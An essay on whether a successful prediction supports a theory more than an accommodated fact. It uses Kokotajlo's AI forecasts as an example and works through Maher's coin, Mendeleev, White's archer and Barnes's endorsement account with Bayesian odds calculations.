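# What a successful prediction shows about the predictor and about the theory

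## Why it matters who predicted what

A theory that predicted a surprising fact seems to deserve more belief than one adjusted afterwards to fit it. Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century over whether this preference is reasonable, since both theories may fit the fact equally well. The dispute is partly about the predictor, because a correct prediction can be evidence of the predictor's good judgement as well as evidence for the theory. If it is evidence of good judgement, the theory may gain support only because such a person holds it.

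In 2021, more than a year before the public had ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story about where AI was heading. In the story, companies spend over $100 million on training a model by 2023, the United States restricts chip exports to China, and language models write notes to themselves while working out an answer. All of that happened, though the chip restrictions came in late 2022 and Kokotajlo had predicted them for mid-2024.

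About four years later the blogger Scott Alexander introduced a far more ambitious forecast, *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and a small team that Alexander had joined as a volunteer. His Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* begins with the 2021 post and says that Kokotajlo "got it all right", though the next lines take some of this back, noting for example that the wave of AI propaganda he expected never came. Alexander then sets out the new theory, in which coding agents speed up AI research itself during 2027 and superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, follows by early 2028. A reader who meets the two forecasts in that order will naturally carry some trust over from the first to the second. Kokotajlo and his co-authors make the link themselves in the summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, where they list "previous forecasting successes" among the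 things that inform the scenario. Alexander does add that the team doesn't count on being as lucky again.

The success of Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions plainly supports the story he told then. But nothing in that story implies an intelligence explosion in 2027, so *AI 2027* could be entirely wrong even if every line of the earlier post were true. The 2021 success can support *AI 2027* only through what it shows about Kokotajlo as a forecaster, or about assumptions he relied on both times.

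Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, called the old forecasts "frighteningly accurate" and asked how they were made. The forecaster said he had asked himself what the obvious next step was from existing technology, and he thought he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He correctly forecast that 2025 would bring AI agents that could use a computer and work for long stretches, but he was wrong about how companies would build them. He expected them to train language models to play games, and they used maths, coding and web research problems instead. An *evaluator*, the person who has to decide how much to believe a theory after seeing who predicted what, will find it harder to divide the credit for a hit like that.

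### Prediction and accommodation

Here, a *prediction* is a true consequence of a theory that nobody used as a reason for proposing or endorsing the theory. An *accommodation* is a known fact that the theorist built the theory to fit, or that was among the reasons for endorsing it. To *endorse* a theory is to publicly assign it a probability high enough that its success or failure reflects on the endorser. *Predictivism* is the view that a fact supports a theory more strongly as a prediction than as an accommodation.

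These definitions depend on whether the theorist used the fact to build the theory, and dates matter only as evidence of that. Earlier writers, as Dellsén (2025) notes in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, commonly required a prediction to come before anyone knew the fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), the trouble with this requirement is that it makes the support for a theory depend on when people happened to learn things. Mercury's orbit is the standard example. Astronomers knew about its odd drift before Einstein, but the philosopher Elie Zahar argued that Einstein had not used the drift in building general relativity. On that reading of the history, which others dispute, the drift was a prediction even though it was already known. Dates are still useful in practice, because a theorist who knew a fact may have tailored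 the theory to it without noticing. This is not a worry with Kokotajlo, because nobody in 2021 could have fitted a story to the events of 2023.

In *State of the field*, Douglas and Magnus (2013) illustrate the appeal of predictivism with three imaginary scientists. The first makes a new prediction from her theory, tests it and succeeds. The second collects evidence and then alters her theory to fit it. The third collects evidence in secret, alters her theory to fit it, and then publicly "predicts" the evidence she already has. Nearly everyone feels that the third scientist has cheated and has claimed more support for her theory than she has. That reaction makes sense only if a theory gets less support from evidence it was altered to fit than from evidence it predicted.

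It is hard to see how a theory's standing could depend on who made a prediction. A theory is the same set of claims whoever wrote it down and for whatever reason, and a fact either follows from those claims or it doesn't. The philosopher Jarrett Leplin complained that a theorist's hopes, knowledge and intentions do not seem relevant enough to have so central a role.

### Updating by odds

A little arithmetic makes the puzzle exact. Write $T$ for the theory and $E$ for the fact. The odds on $T$ are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, then takes this form:

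$$\frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(\neg T \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E \mid \neg T)} \times \frac{P(T)}{P(\neg T)}$$

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an evaluator gives $T$ a 10% chance. $T$ implies $E$, and she thinks $E$ has a 25% chance if $T$ is false. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.25, which is 4. Her odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 4/13 or about 31%. A second fact of the same strength would raise the odds to 16:9, or 64%, provided that the two facts are independent if $T$ is false. A ratio of 1 leaves her odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

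The evaluator multiplies by 4 whether the theorist foresaw $E$ or worked backwards from it, because the calculation doesn't depend on dates or motives.

Some philosophers have claimed that a fact gives no support to a theory built to fit it. Ronald Giere argued that such a fact never had a chance of refuting the theory. Colin Howson answered that this confuses the fact with the experiment that produced it, which could have come out otherwise. He gave a counterexample, here with figures added. Someone draws a ticket 1,000 times from an urn with an unknown mix of black and white tickets, putting it back each time, and gets black 620 times. The hypothesis that about 62% of the tickets are black comes from the data, and the data support it very well. Douglas and Magnus report that most predictivists now accept that a fact can support a theory built to fit it, and claim only that predicted facts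 support a theory *more*.

The odds formula has its own problem with old facts. If the evaluator already knows $E$, she gives it probability 1 whether or not $T$ is true, so the ratio is 1 and $E$ seems to support nothing. Howson's solution was to calculate the probabilities as though she had not yet learned $E$. This is slightly artificial, but without it a known fact could never support a theory, and the urn example shows that known facts do.

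### Mill and Keynes

John Stuart Mill thought the preference for predictions was simply a mistake. His opponent William Whewell held that a theory which correctly foretells a surprising result cannot have done so by chance, and so must be true. He compared the theorist to someone copying an inscription whose last few letters are covered up: if the copyist guesses those letters correctly, he must have understood the text. Mill replied that a reading which made sense of every visible letter would probably fit the few hidden ones too, even if it was the wrong reading. Fulfilled predictions were, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him from 1843, "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and he found it strange that scientific thinkers should make much of them. His example was the wave theory of light, which treated light as vibrations in an elastic fluid called the ether.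 If light obeys the laws of such vibrations in many respects, he argued, it is no great surprise when it obeys them in one more, and the agreement doesn't prove that there is a fluid. (There wasn't.)

In terms of odds, Mill is saying that the likelihood ratio for one more success is close to 1, because a false theory that had succeeded so far would probably get the next case right too. This argument is good when the new fact resembles the old ones, but much weaker when it is of a different kind, because a false theory is then less likely to keep succeeding.

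John Maynard Keynes went further and explained why people overvalue predictions. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) he called their special virtue "altogether imaginary". He observed that when somebody proposes a hypothesis before looking at the evidence, there is commonly some ground for it in what was already known, whereas a hypothesis constructed to suit the figures may have no other support. The hypothesis that came first is therefore usually better supported, and people credit its timing when they should credit those earlier grounds. If it had no such grounds and was "merely a guess", the lucky fact that it came first adds nothing.

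Suppose a theory with independent grounds starts at 10%, as before, or odds of 1 to 9, and a theory constructed to fit $E$ starts at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Both imply $E$, which multiplies the odds of each by 4, raising the first theory to about 31% and the second to just under 4%. The gap comes entirely from the starting odds, but anyone looking only at the final probabilities would have the illusion that $E$ had given far more support to the theory that predicted it.

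Howson put the argument in a sharper form, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation* apply it to Mercury. General relativity implies the drift in the planet's orbit without any added assumption. Newton's theory implies it if we also assume that the sun is flattened by just the right amount. But Newton's theory with that assumption is a stronger claim than Newton's theory alone, so it can't be more probable. So even if an evaluator thought Newton's and Einstein's theories equally likely at the outset, she would rate the patched version of Newton's theory below Einstein's, both before and after considering the drift, without needing to know who thought of what, or when.

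An evaluator who could see and weigh everybody's grounds for a theory would not need to know who predicted what. Usually she can't, because scientists have reasons they have never written down, and a layman can't weigh even the published ones. She can infer from an early proposal that the proposer probably had some reason for it, and the later success seems to bear on whether that reason was good. Some people held that a statistician does better to come to the figures with no prior theory, because anyone who had one would be tempted to cook the evidence to suit it. Keynes thought this view had no logical basis and deserved attention only where the investigator's impartiality was in doubt, but an evaluator judging strangers is nearly always in some doubt about their impartiality.

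So Keynes's explanation, which he meant to make the predictor irrelevant, leads back to the predictor's reasons. Kokotajlo made some of his public: he told Collier that he had looked at the researcher Ajeya Cotra's work on how fast models were growing and extended the trend. Readers can check that trend, but his prediction also relied heavily on his sense of which next step was obvious, which is much harder to check.

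### What a prediction might be a sign of

After Keynes's argument, predictivism can still mean two things. *Strong* predictivism holds that prediction is better than accommodation in itself. *Weak* predictivism holds that prediction matters because it is a sign of something else that matters. If an evaluator could observe that other thing directly, and learning that a theorist predicted $E$ should then make no further difference to her, only weak predictivism is correct. Philosophers call this *screening off*, meaning that once she knows one fact, another becomes irrelevant to the conclusion. Roger White, who defends a version of the strong view, wrote in 2003 that the weak view "is not controversial", and several declared opponents of predictivism grant it in some form.

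Philosophers disagree about what a successful prediction is a sign of. Peter Lipton takes it as a sign that the theorist has not fudged the theory by distorting it to fit an awkward fact. John Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), denies that the order of theory and evidence matters at all. He takes a successful prediction as a sign that the theorist did not need the fact to set one of the theory's free parameters, the values that its core idea leaves open. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, take it as a sign that the theorist has not overfitted by treating random errors in the data as part of the pattern.

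Hitchcock and Sober's answer also gives a case of screening off. Statisticians can score a model by how well it fits the data, with a deduction for each adjustable parameter. On their account, an evaluator who can work out that score for two rival models gains nothing by asking which modeller saw the data before building the model. If she knows only that one modeller predicted what the other accommodated, that history gives her some evidence about the scores.

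There may be no single right answer. Douglas and Magnus think prediction is a sign of different good things in different settings, since overfitting is the main worry when someone fits a curve to data but much less of a worry when physicists compare whole theories. Accommodation can even have an advantage over prediction. Dellsén argues that accommodated data are less likely than predicted data to be manipulated or fabricated, presumably because a scientist who has already staked her reputation on a result has a motive to get it.

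Fudging, free parameters and overfitting are all features of a particular theory or of how somebody made it. Patrick Maher, and later White, looked instead at the person making the prediction. They argue that a successful prediction is a sign of the predictor's *reliability*, meaning how likely her way of choosing theories or making forecasts is to be right. Barnes has a similar view, that success confirms her *background beliefs*, the often unstated assumptions and reasons from which she judges theories. This focus on the predictor is what matters in cases like Kokotajlo's. An evaluator can't tell from his not overfitting in 2021 whether he and his colleagues have overfitted in *AI 2027*, but if he has a good way of thinking about AI, he could have used it both times.

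## From a correct forecast to a reliable forecaster

### Maher's coin

The simplest case for crediting the predictor is a coin-tossing example from Maher (1988), *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*. It involves two people, here called Sam and Ruth. Sam watches 99 tosses of a normal-looking coin and writes down the results, which show no pattern. When an experimenter asks him for the outcomes of the first 100 tosses, he reads out his 99 results and predicts heads for the 100th. Ruth has to list all 100 results before anyone tosses the coin. The first 99 tosses then match her list, which also has heads for the 100th.

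People told Maher that the chance of heads on the 100th toss was around 1/2 in Sam's case and near 1 in Ruth's. Yet if the two lists are the same, Sam and Ruth hold the same theory (the list), and the same 99 facts agree with it. The only difference is that Ruth predicted those facts and Sam accommodated them.

Maher's informants reasoned that Sam is probably guessing about the last toss and that Ruth almost certainly isn't. A guesser would get 99 tosses right about once in $6 \times 10^{29}$ attempts, so it is more plausible that Ruth has some method, such as rigging the coin, than that she was so lucky.

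How many correct calls would it take to persuade a sceptic? Suppose an evaluator thinks that one person in a million has a perfect method for calling this coin and that everyone else guesses. Someone with the method gets every call right, and a guesser gets each call right half the time, so every correct call doubles the odds that Ruth has the method. After 20 correct calls the odds are

$$\frac{1}{999{,}999} \times 2^{20} \approx 1.05$$

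or 1.05 to 1, a probability of about 51%. Her next call is certain to be right if she has the method and has an even chance if she doesn't. That comes to 0.51 + 0.49 × 0.5, or about 76%. Ten more correct calls make a method almost certain.

| Correct calls made in advance | Odds that Ruth has a method | Chance that her next call is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999,999 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 to 977 | 50.05% |
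| 20 | 1.05 to 1 | 76% |
| 25 | 34 to 1 | 98.6% |
| 30 | 1,074 to 1 | 99.95% |

The same evaluator learns nothing about Sam from the 99 results he read out. A guesser would have read them out as correctly as someone with a perfect method, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds that Sam has a method stay at one to 999,999. If he had seen only the first 79 tosses and then called the next 20 correctly, his odds would be the same as Ruth's after 20 tosses.

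The fact that Bayes's theorem takes no account of dates does not refute predictivism, though several philosophers have thought it does. Maher accepts that the probability of a theory depends only on the theory and the evidence. But the evaluator's evidence includes both the 99 results and whether the person had seen them before making the list, and nothing in Bayes's theorem allows her to ignore the latter. Herbert Simon pointed this out in 1955.

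The 99 results strongly support Sam's list. Before the first toss, the list had one chance in $2^{100}$ of being entirely right, and after 99 tosses it has one chance in two. But the probability rose only because 99 of its items have been confirmed. Those results give no evidence about the last toss, the only one left to forecast.

### The general result and where it fails

Maher proved a general version. Let $r$ be the evaluator's probability, once she has seen the evidence, that the person's method is reliable. Let $\delta$ be the chance that the theory is true if the method is no better than picking at random. For the moment "reliable" means perfectly reliable, so a reliable method always yields a true theory, and

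$$P(\text{theory}) = r + (1 - r)\,\delta$$

For the coin, $\delta$ is 1/2. Maher showed that, under certain assumptions, $r$ is higher after a successful prediction than after a successful accommodation. A higher $r$ makes the theory more probable, as long as $\delta$ is below 1.

He concluded that how someone found a hypothesis affects how well the evidence supports it, if some ways of finding hypotheses are better than others and successful predictions are evidence of which ones are better. Karl Popper and most philosophers of science until then had held that how a hypothesis was found makes no difference to its support.

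Dellsén counts twelve assumptions in all, and Maher thought it a merit of his account that it shows how predictivism can fail. It fails if the evaluator is already sure that the person has a method, or sure that she doesn't, because then no success can change $r$. It can also fail if the experimenter cheats. Suppose he secretly tosses the coin beforehand, then runs Sam's version if the 100th toss was heads and Ruth's if it was tails. Anyone who knew this would bet against Ruth's last call, however well she had done so far.

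A more realistic failure occurs if guessers are more willing to make forecasts than people who have a method. Making a forecast is then evidence of guessing. Maher thought this problem was mostly absent from science, because a scientist who makes an unprecedented prediction is presumably confident in his method, and Maher took such confidence as a sign that the method is good, or at least not as a sign that it is bad. That seems fair for a chemist who stakes his reputation on predicting an undiscovered element, but it is much less safe where bold forecasts win attention whether or not they come true.

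The assumption that a method is either perfect or worthless is artificial, since it means that a single wrong call would prove that Ruth was guessing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maher dropped it in 1990. He let reliability take any value on a continuous scale and showed that the advantage of prediction remains, because success raises the evaluator's estimate of how likely the person is to be right.

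Suppose that one person in a million calls coin tosses correctly 90% of the time and the rest guess. Twenty correct calls out of 20 are about 127,000 times as probable from a skilled caller as from a guesser, which leaves the odds that the caller is skilled at about 1 to 8. Eighteen out of 20 (in a given order) are still about 1,600 times as probable from a skilled caller. Some misses therefore don't rule out skill, but because skilled callers can miss, the evaluator needs a longer record before she can trust anyone.

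### When the pattern is visible

In 2001 the philosopher Marc Lange changed one detail of the story, supposing that the 99 results strictly alternate between tails and heads. Ruth again predicted them all, Sam again saw them before making a call, and both expect the 100th toss to continue the alternation. Now we have little or no reason to trust Ruth's call more than Sam's. Lange concluded that if we trust Ruth more in Maher's original story, it can't be merely because she predicted the results and Sam accommodated them.

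Lange's own explanation uses Nelson Goodman's notion of an *arbitrary conjunction*, a statement whose parts are so unrelated that finding one part true gives no reason to believe the rest. "The sun contains helium and 17 is a prime number" is an example. A random-looking list of tosses seems to be another, which is why Sam's 99 confirmed items don't make us believe his 100th. Ruth's success suggests that her list wasn't arbitrary, and that there is, in Lange's words, "something we have not noticed that ties the sequence together". In the alternating list, we can see the pattern ourselves.

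The odds calculation gives the same answer. Suppose an evaluator thinks that one coin in a million alternates in exactly this way and that the rest are fair. Each further alternating toss doubles the odds that this is such a coin, so after 20 of them she is 76% confident that the next toss will continue the pattern, even if only Sam predicts it. After 99 she is practically certain. In Maher's formula $\delta$ is then very close to 1. The gap in probability between Ruth's theory and Sam's is $(1-\delta)$ times the gap between their values of $r$, so it shrinks to almost nothing however impressive Ruth may be. Maher's theorem still holds in Lange's example, but the effect can be too small to matter.

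So the predictor matters to the extent that the evaluator can't see for herself why the forecast should come true. Ruth's prediction about the alternating coin is still evidence of her ability, since few guessers would have written down 99 alternations before the first toss. If somebody produced a new coin, it would be sensible to ask her about it rather than Sam. But her ability isn't needed to predict the next toss of the alternating coin, because everyone can see the pattern. Likewise, a reader needs Kokotajlo's record less to judge the trend he extended than to judge the steps he found obvious.

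John Worrall rejects Lange's notion of arbitrariness because astronomers' records of the position of Mars look arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know Kepler's laws of planetary motion, and with enough ingenuity we could find some rule behind any set of data. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, finds this objection compelling. It counts against treating arbitrariness as a fixed property of a theory, but it hardly affects the use of Lange's example here, which is to show that a pattern may be invisible to one person and plain to another. Someone who knew Kepler's laws could predict the position of Mars for years before an onlooker had any idea how, and the onlooker would be right to be impressed.

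### Mendeleev's table

Maher's scientific example was the periodic table. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the 62 elements in his table by atomic weight, found that their properties recurred at intervals, and claimed that the gaps in the pattern belonged to undiscovered elements. He described three of them in detail. Chemists were sceptical until Lecoq de Boisbaudran found gallium, which matched one description, and Nilson later found scandium, which matched another. The Royal Society gave Mendeleev a medal in 1882, four years before Winkler found the third, germanium.

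Maher asks why the discovery of two elements changed so many chemists' minds, when it increased the evidence only from 62 elements to 64. He thinks the only plausible explanation is that Mendeleev had predicted both elements, and that this gave chemists a new respect for his method of looking for patterns among the elements. The method had previously had a poor reputation. When John Newlands presented an earlier arrangement to the Chemical Society in 1866, someone asked him whether he had tried putting the elements in alphabetical order.

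Colin Howson and the physicist and historian Allan Franklin agreed with Maher about the coin but not about the chemistry. They argue in *Maher, Mendeleev and Bayesianism* (1991) that the equivalent of Ruth's method in Mendeleev's case is the theory of the periodic table itself. If that theory is true, gallium and scandium exist, so their discovery supports it equally whether or not Mendeleev had heard of them when he drew it up. Chemists changed their minds because no other plausible theory explained the known elements and the new ones together.

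This explains the jump in confidence better than Maher allowed. Suppose a chemist thought that, if Mendeleev's theory was wrong, each of his descriptions had a 5% chance of being matched by a new element. Although two matches add only two elements to the existing 62, they would multiply the odds on the theory by 20 × 20, or 400 (taking the two as independent), whatever the chemist thought of Mendeleev himself.

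Howson and Franklin also told a story meant to make the predictivist view look silly. Mendeleev works out his table in private. Other chemists discover the elements, and he then publishes the table and shows that they fit. Later he reveals that he had the table before the discoveries. In a passage that Hudson (2006) quotes at length in *Howson on Novel Prediction*, they say that "this autobiographical revelation should have made no difference" to the strength of the evidence. They conclude that "science really is not coin-flipping".

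Hudson replied that their own formula for the coin leads to predictivism in chemistry too. If the scientific community thinks a theorist is unlikely to have advance knowledge, a successful prediction can change its mind considerably. If it already takes this knowledge for granted, prediction and accommodation have the same effect. This is right, and it means that a surprising success raises confidence in an unknown forecaster more than in a trusted one. But Hudson also held that 99 correct results are much more probable if Sam has a method, yet don't change the probability that he has one. Howson (2007), in *Reply to Hudson*, pointed out that this is impossible, because evidence that is more probable on a claim than on its denial always raises the probability of the claim. Howson's own treatment avoids the mistake because Sam will read back whatever results he is given, which makes the results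 equally probable with or without a method.

Much of the disagreement is about what "method" means. If it means the periodic law, then Howson and Franklin are correct that Mendeleev's biography is irrelevant, because the law's content doesn't depend on who has seen which evidence. But Maher meant Mendeleev's way of arriving at theories, which could have led him to a different table. A chemist who suspected that numerical patterns among the elements were mostly coincidence would have more reason to doubt that suspicion after a successful prediction than after seeing a table arranged to fit known facts.

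Maher replied to Howson and Franklin in 1993. According to the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he clarified that he was concerned with whether the theorist had used the evidence to build the theory, not with dates. Syrjänen reports that Maher also added a condition to his proof, requiring the evaluator to be uncertain beforehand what hypothesis the method will produce. This condition seems to rule out treating the periodic law itself as the method, since anyone who has the law can work out what follows from it.

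On Maher's clarified view, the secret table matters to a chemist who suspected Mendeleev of arranging his published table to make room for the new elements, because it shows he didn't need to. How much it matters depends, as with Lange's alternating coin, on what she can work out without it. It adds next to nothing if the places for gallium and scandium follow plainly from the arrangement of the other 62 elements, since she can check that herself, but it adds something if the scheme was loose enough for the elements to be rearranged. Howson and Franklin's story is persuasive largely because we know the finished table so well.

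They also objected that it makes no sense to speak of the chance that a theory is true given that a certain method produced it, which in their view stretches the notion of chance to "quite impossible lengths". Anyone can work out how often someone guessing coin tosses will succeed, but nobody has a list of all the theories that "looking for patterns" might have produced, with the true ones marked. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants an exact value of $r$ for a scientist, but less of a problem for Maher's qualitative conclusion, which only requires that some ways of arriving at theories are better than others and that an evaluator can be unsure how good a given one is.

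Even with coin tosses, the starting odds that a predictor is reliable need to be chosen carefully. Howson imagines so many computers printing different sequences that one is bound to match all 99 tosses, though it has no method for predicting them. Real forecasters are also numerous, so judging them raises a similar problem, which needs separate treatment.

### White's archer

Roger White (2003) reaches a similar conclusion by a shorter argument. He starts from a popular defence of predictivism that he, like several others, thinks fallacious. On this defence, if a theorist built her theory to fit a fact, the way she built it explains the fit, but if she didn't, only the theory's truth could explain it. The mistake is to suppose that the fit has a cause. A theory entails a fact as a matter of logic, just as 7 is prime as a matter of arithmetic, and nothing the theorist did could make it so.

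White wants to explain why the theorist *selected* a theory that entails the datum when she could have selected any number of others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers two explanations. She may have designed her theory to entail the datum, or her selection may have been reliably aimed at the truth, which means roughly that whatever led her to the theory "gave her a good chance of arriving at the truth". Her selecting a theory that fits is evidence that she was reliable if she did not design it to fit, but not if she did, because the design already explains her selection.

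White compares the theorist to an archer. We can picture all possible theories spread over a wall, with the true theory as a dot too small for anyone to see. A large red circle contains every theory that entails the datum, including the true one, since the datum is true. A spectator learns that the archer's arrow has landed somewhere in the red. If she was aiming at the dot, this is a sign that she shoots well, and therefore that the arrow may be on the dot. If she was aiming only at the red, she would probably have hit it anyway, and the spectator has no new reason to think she can hit anything smaller.

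Either way, the spectator knows that the arrow is in the red, which rules out most of the wall. Any fact that a theory entails gives it this ordinary kind of support, whether or not the theory was designed to entail it. White's claim is about the extra support that comes from learning about the archer.

Suppose an evaluator gives a theorist a probability of 0.2 of being reliable, or odds of 1 to 4. She thinks a reliable theorist who ignored the datum would have an 80% chance of choosing a theory that fits it, and an unreliable one who ignored it would have a 10% chance. An undesigned fit is therefore eight times as likely if the theorist is reliable, so it raises the odds to 8 to 4 and the probability of reliability to 2/3. A designed fit is equally likely from both kinds of theorist, so it leaves the probability at 0.2.

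To judge a theory by its theorist's reliability, the evaluator needs to know how often each kind of theorist is right. Suppose a theory that fits the datum has a 50% chance of being true if it comes from a reliable theorist and a 5% chance if it comes from an unreliable one. Then the undesigned theory has about a 35% chance of being true, and the designed theory has a 14% chance. This advantage is large, but the undesigned theory is still more likely to be false than true, because its theorist may be unreliable and even a reliable theorist can be wrong.

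In this example, designing a theory to fit the datum leaves the probability that the theorist is reliable unchanged, so an evaluator who had good reason to think highly of her can continue to do so. If the evaluator thinks there is an even chance that the theorist used the datum, whether or not she is reliable, a fit has a 90% chance from a reliable theorist and a 55% chance from an unreliable one. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to about 1.6, and the probability of reliability rises only to 29%. Uncertainty about whether the datum was used therefore removes most of the benefit of a fit, so on White's view historians have good reason to argue over whether Einstein used the drift in Mercury's orbit.

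### Would a fully informed evaluator still care?

So far the argument fits the weak view that prediction is merely a sign of something else, in this case reliability. White defends a stronger thesis, which he calls *Strong Predictionism*. He claims that a theory used to predict certain data typically has stronger support than one deliberately built to accommodate them, even for an evaluator who understands the theory completely and has seen everything the theorist relied on. Hitchcock and Sober's evaluator could work out the scores of two rival models, so she no longer needed to ask who had seen the data first. White denies that an evaluator can usually dismiss the question in this way.

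His reason is that we can know all the evidence without knowing how good we are at weighing it. A theorist who selects a theory relies on her eyesight, her instruments, and principles for judging which theory the evidence favours. These may be more or less reliable, and in White's word they aren't entirely "transparent" to us. Scientists who prefer simple theories, for example, may know every relevant measurement and still be unsure how far that preference leads to true theories in their field. If a theory they chose for its simplicity then predicts something new, they have some evidence that the preference is reliable. In the invented example, the evaluator's 0.2 can be a doubt about standards she shares with the theorist, and rereading the evidence won't remove it.

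This part of White's case is convincing. People learn how good their judgement is partly by seeing whether it proves right, and someone who understands every step of an argument can still wonder whether she is good at assessing arguments of that kind.

It is more doubtful that White's account is a strong form of predictivism. The strong view requires prediction to be better in itself, but on White's account prediction is better only because of what it shows about the theorist's reliability. If the evaluator in the example knew for certain that the theorist was reliable, the theory's probability would be 50% whether the fit was designed or not, so reliability screens off prediction. Dellsén accordingly puts White among the weak predictivists, along with Maher and Lange. White could answer that no scientist ever has such knowledge, so the screening off never happens in practice. That seems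 true, but then the disagreement is mostly about which facts a "fully informed" evaluator should have.

A harder question is whether the evaluator needs to know what the theorist did. Worrall, and Jarrett Leplin in a different way, hold that a fact counts as a prediction if the theorist did not *need* it to arrive at the theory, even if the theorist used it. An evaluator who has all the evidence and shares the theorist's standards can set the datum aside and ask whether the remaining evidence, weighed by those standards, would have picked out the theory. If it would have, the datum confirms the standards, whether the theorist predicted it or worked backwards from it. On this reasoning, the evaluator does not need to know how the theorist arrived at the theory, and a careful accommodator's theory can earn all the credit that White reserves for the predictor.

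White's defender can reply that this kind of exercise is very hard to do honestly. Someone who knows the outcome will tend to find that the earlier evidence pointed to it all along. A real prediction is better evidence because the theorist had to choose without knowing the outcome.

That is a good reply for human evaluators, but it makes the advantage of prediction depend on their inability to forget the datum. An evaluator who could temporarily forget it would not need to know the theorist's history.

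Other critics object to considering the theorist at all. Peter Lipton thought that science should evaluate theories, not theorists, and Syrjänen adds that no textbook he knows of tells scientists to judge a prediction by the reliability of the person who made it. The case of the physicist Hannes Alfvén gives this objection some support. He made successful novel predictions, but other physicists still rejected his research programme because they found its basic assumptions unacceptable. This is consistent with Maher's and White's views, since they claim only that success adds something to a theory's standing, but it is harder to explain for anyone who thinks success usually adds a lot.

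Worrall also doubts that anyone could say how reliable a theorist is after a success. Neither White nor Maher has a way to show that the figure should be 0.8 rather than 0.6 or 0.2. The figures in the archer example are invented. Any likelihood ratio above 1 would give an effect in the same direction, but a ratio of 1.1 would make it negligible. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall argues that Maher's account is best regarded as a less well formulated version of his own.

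His example is a theorist who correctly predicts nine earthquakes in a row. Worrall says she must have a well-confirmed theory of seismic activity, and that the predictions confirm it directly, so we don't need to infer first that she is reliable and then that her theory is true. This is right for a seismologist who can read the theory and derive the nine predictions from it. Such a seismologist would believe the theory even if its inventor had reached it by shaky reasoning, just as anyone can continue Lange's alternating sequence without Ruth. But a townsman who has heard the nine forecasts, and couldn't follow the theory if he saw it, can't judge the theory this way. If the theorist warns of a tenth earthquake, he has to decide whether to leave his house from what he knows about her.

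## What an endorsement reveals about a scientist's background beliefs

Scientists are often in the townsman's position. A chemist who uses a theory from physics has rarely worked through the evidence for it, and mostly goes by what physicists think of it. The philosopher Eric Christian Barnes published a first version of his account of prediction in 2005. In *The Paradox of Predictivism*, Barnes (2008) argued that a correct prediction is evidence of the predictor's general credibility, and that this matters because scientists depend heavily on one another's judgement.

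Barnes's chapter *Epistemic pluralism* begins with two bookmakers. John studies the strengths and weaknesses of the Dallas Cowboys and gives them a 0.5 chance of winning their next game. Then he learns that Trish, whose opinion he respects, puts the chance at 0.01. She may know about an injury that he hasn't heard of, or she may have made a mistake. He can't tell which, but it would be odd for him to ignore her estimate.

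According to a summary on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, a 1998 article by Barnes defended averaging opinions under certain conditions. How far John should move would then depend on the weights, which might reflect how much evidence each person has that the other lacks, or their track records. If John weights the two opinions equally, he arrives at about 0.26, and if he gives Trish's three quarters of the weight, he arrives at about 0.13.

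Barnes calls an evaluator who treats other people's publicly stated probabilities as evidence an *epistemic pluralist*. An *epistemic individualist* forms her own judgment from the scientific evidence alone. John Earman, another philosopher of science, took the individualist side, writing that it is "fundamental to science that opinions be evidence-driven". The pluralist can answer that Trish's figure is evidence if she is usually right, much as a thermometer reading is. Earman still has a point, because if everyone only copied other people's probabilities, none of those probabilities would be based on the scientific evidence.

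### What counts as an endorsement

Barnes also wrote the entry on prediction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so its summary of his view is his own. To endorse a theory, a scientist must post a probability that is at least as high as the evaluator's and high enough for him to get credit if the theory succeeds. If the evaluator gives a theory 10%, a scientist who posts 5% has not endorsed it. One who posts 11% probably hasn't either, because someone who thought a theory would very likely fail gets little credit when it succeeds.

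Barnes thinks accounts of prediction should ask on what grounds a person *endorsed* a theory, rather than whether the theorist used a fact to *build* it, as most earlier accounts did. On his definition, a fact $N$ that follows from a theory $T$ is a novel confirmation of $T$, relative to a person, if that person endorsed $T$ on evidence that did not include observations supporting $N$. He calls this *endorsement novelty*. The definition excludes only observations because anyone who believes $T$ and knows that it implies $N$ already has a theoretical reason to expect $N$.

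The two approaches can give different answers. Suppose a chemist thinks of a theory while trying to explain $N$, but finds it implausible and sets it aside. Years later she comes across other evidence that would have convinced her by itself, and she endorses the theory because of it. She built the theory to fit $N$, yet on Barnes's definition $N$ is a novel confirmation, because her confidence doesn't rest on it. Now suppose a colleague endorses a different theory only because $N$ turned out to be true. For him $N$ is not novel, even though the theory's inventor had never heard of it. That seems right if the aim is to learn about the colleague's judgement, since he didn't commit himself until he knew that $N$ was true.

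Barnes claims two further advantages for his definition. It makes prediction a matter of degree, because the more strongly someone endorses a theory, the more strongly he predicts its consequences. It also ignores how the inventor arrived at the theory, and so respects the distinction many philosophers of science accept between how someone discovers a theory and what justifies believing it.

His definition partly answers Leplin's complaint that a theorist's hopes and intentions have no bearing on a theory's standing. Barnes uses *biographicalism* for the view that facts about scientists' lives matter in judging their theories, and he thinks predictivism seems paradoxical because it implies this view. Part of the objection is practical, since historians often learn how somebody arrived at a theory only from the archives, long after scientists have made up their minds about it. Somebody's grounds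 for endorsing a theory are easier to find, because scientists publish arguments for their theories but seldom describe in print how they thought of them.

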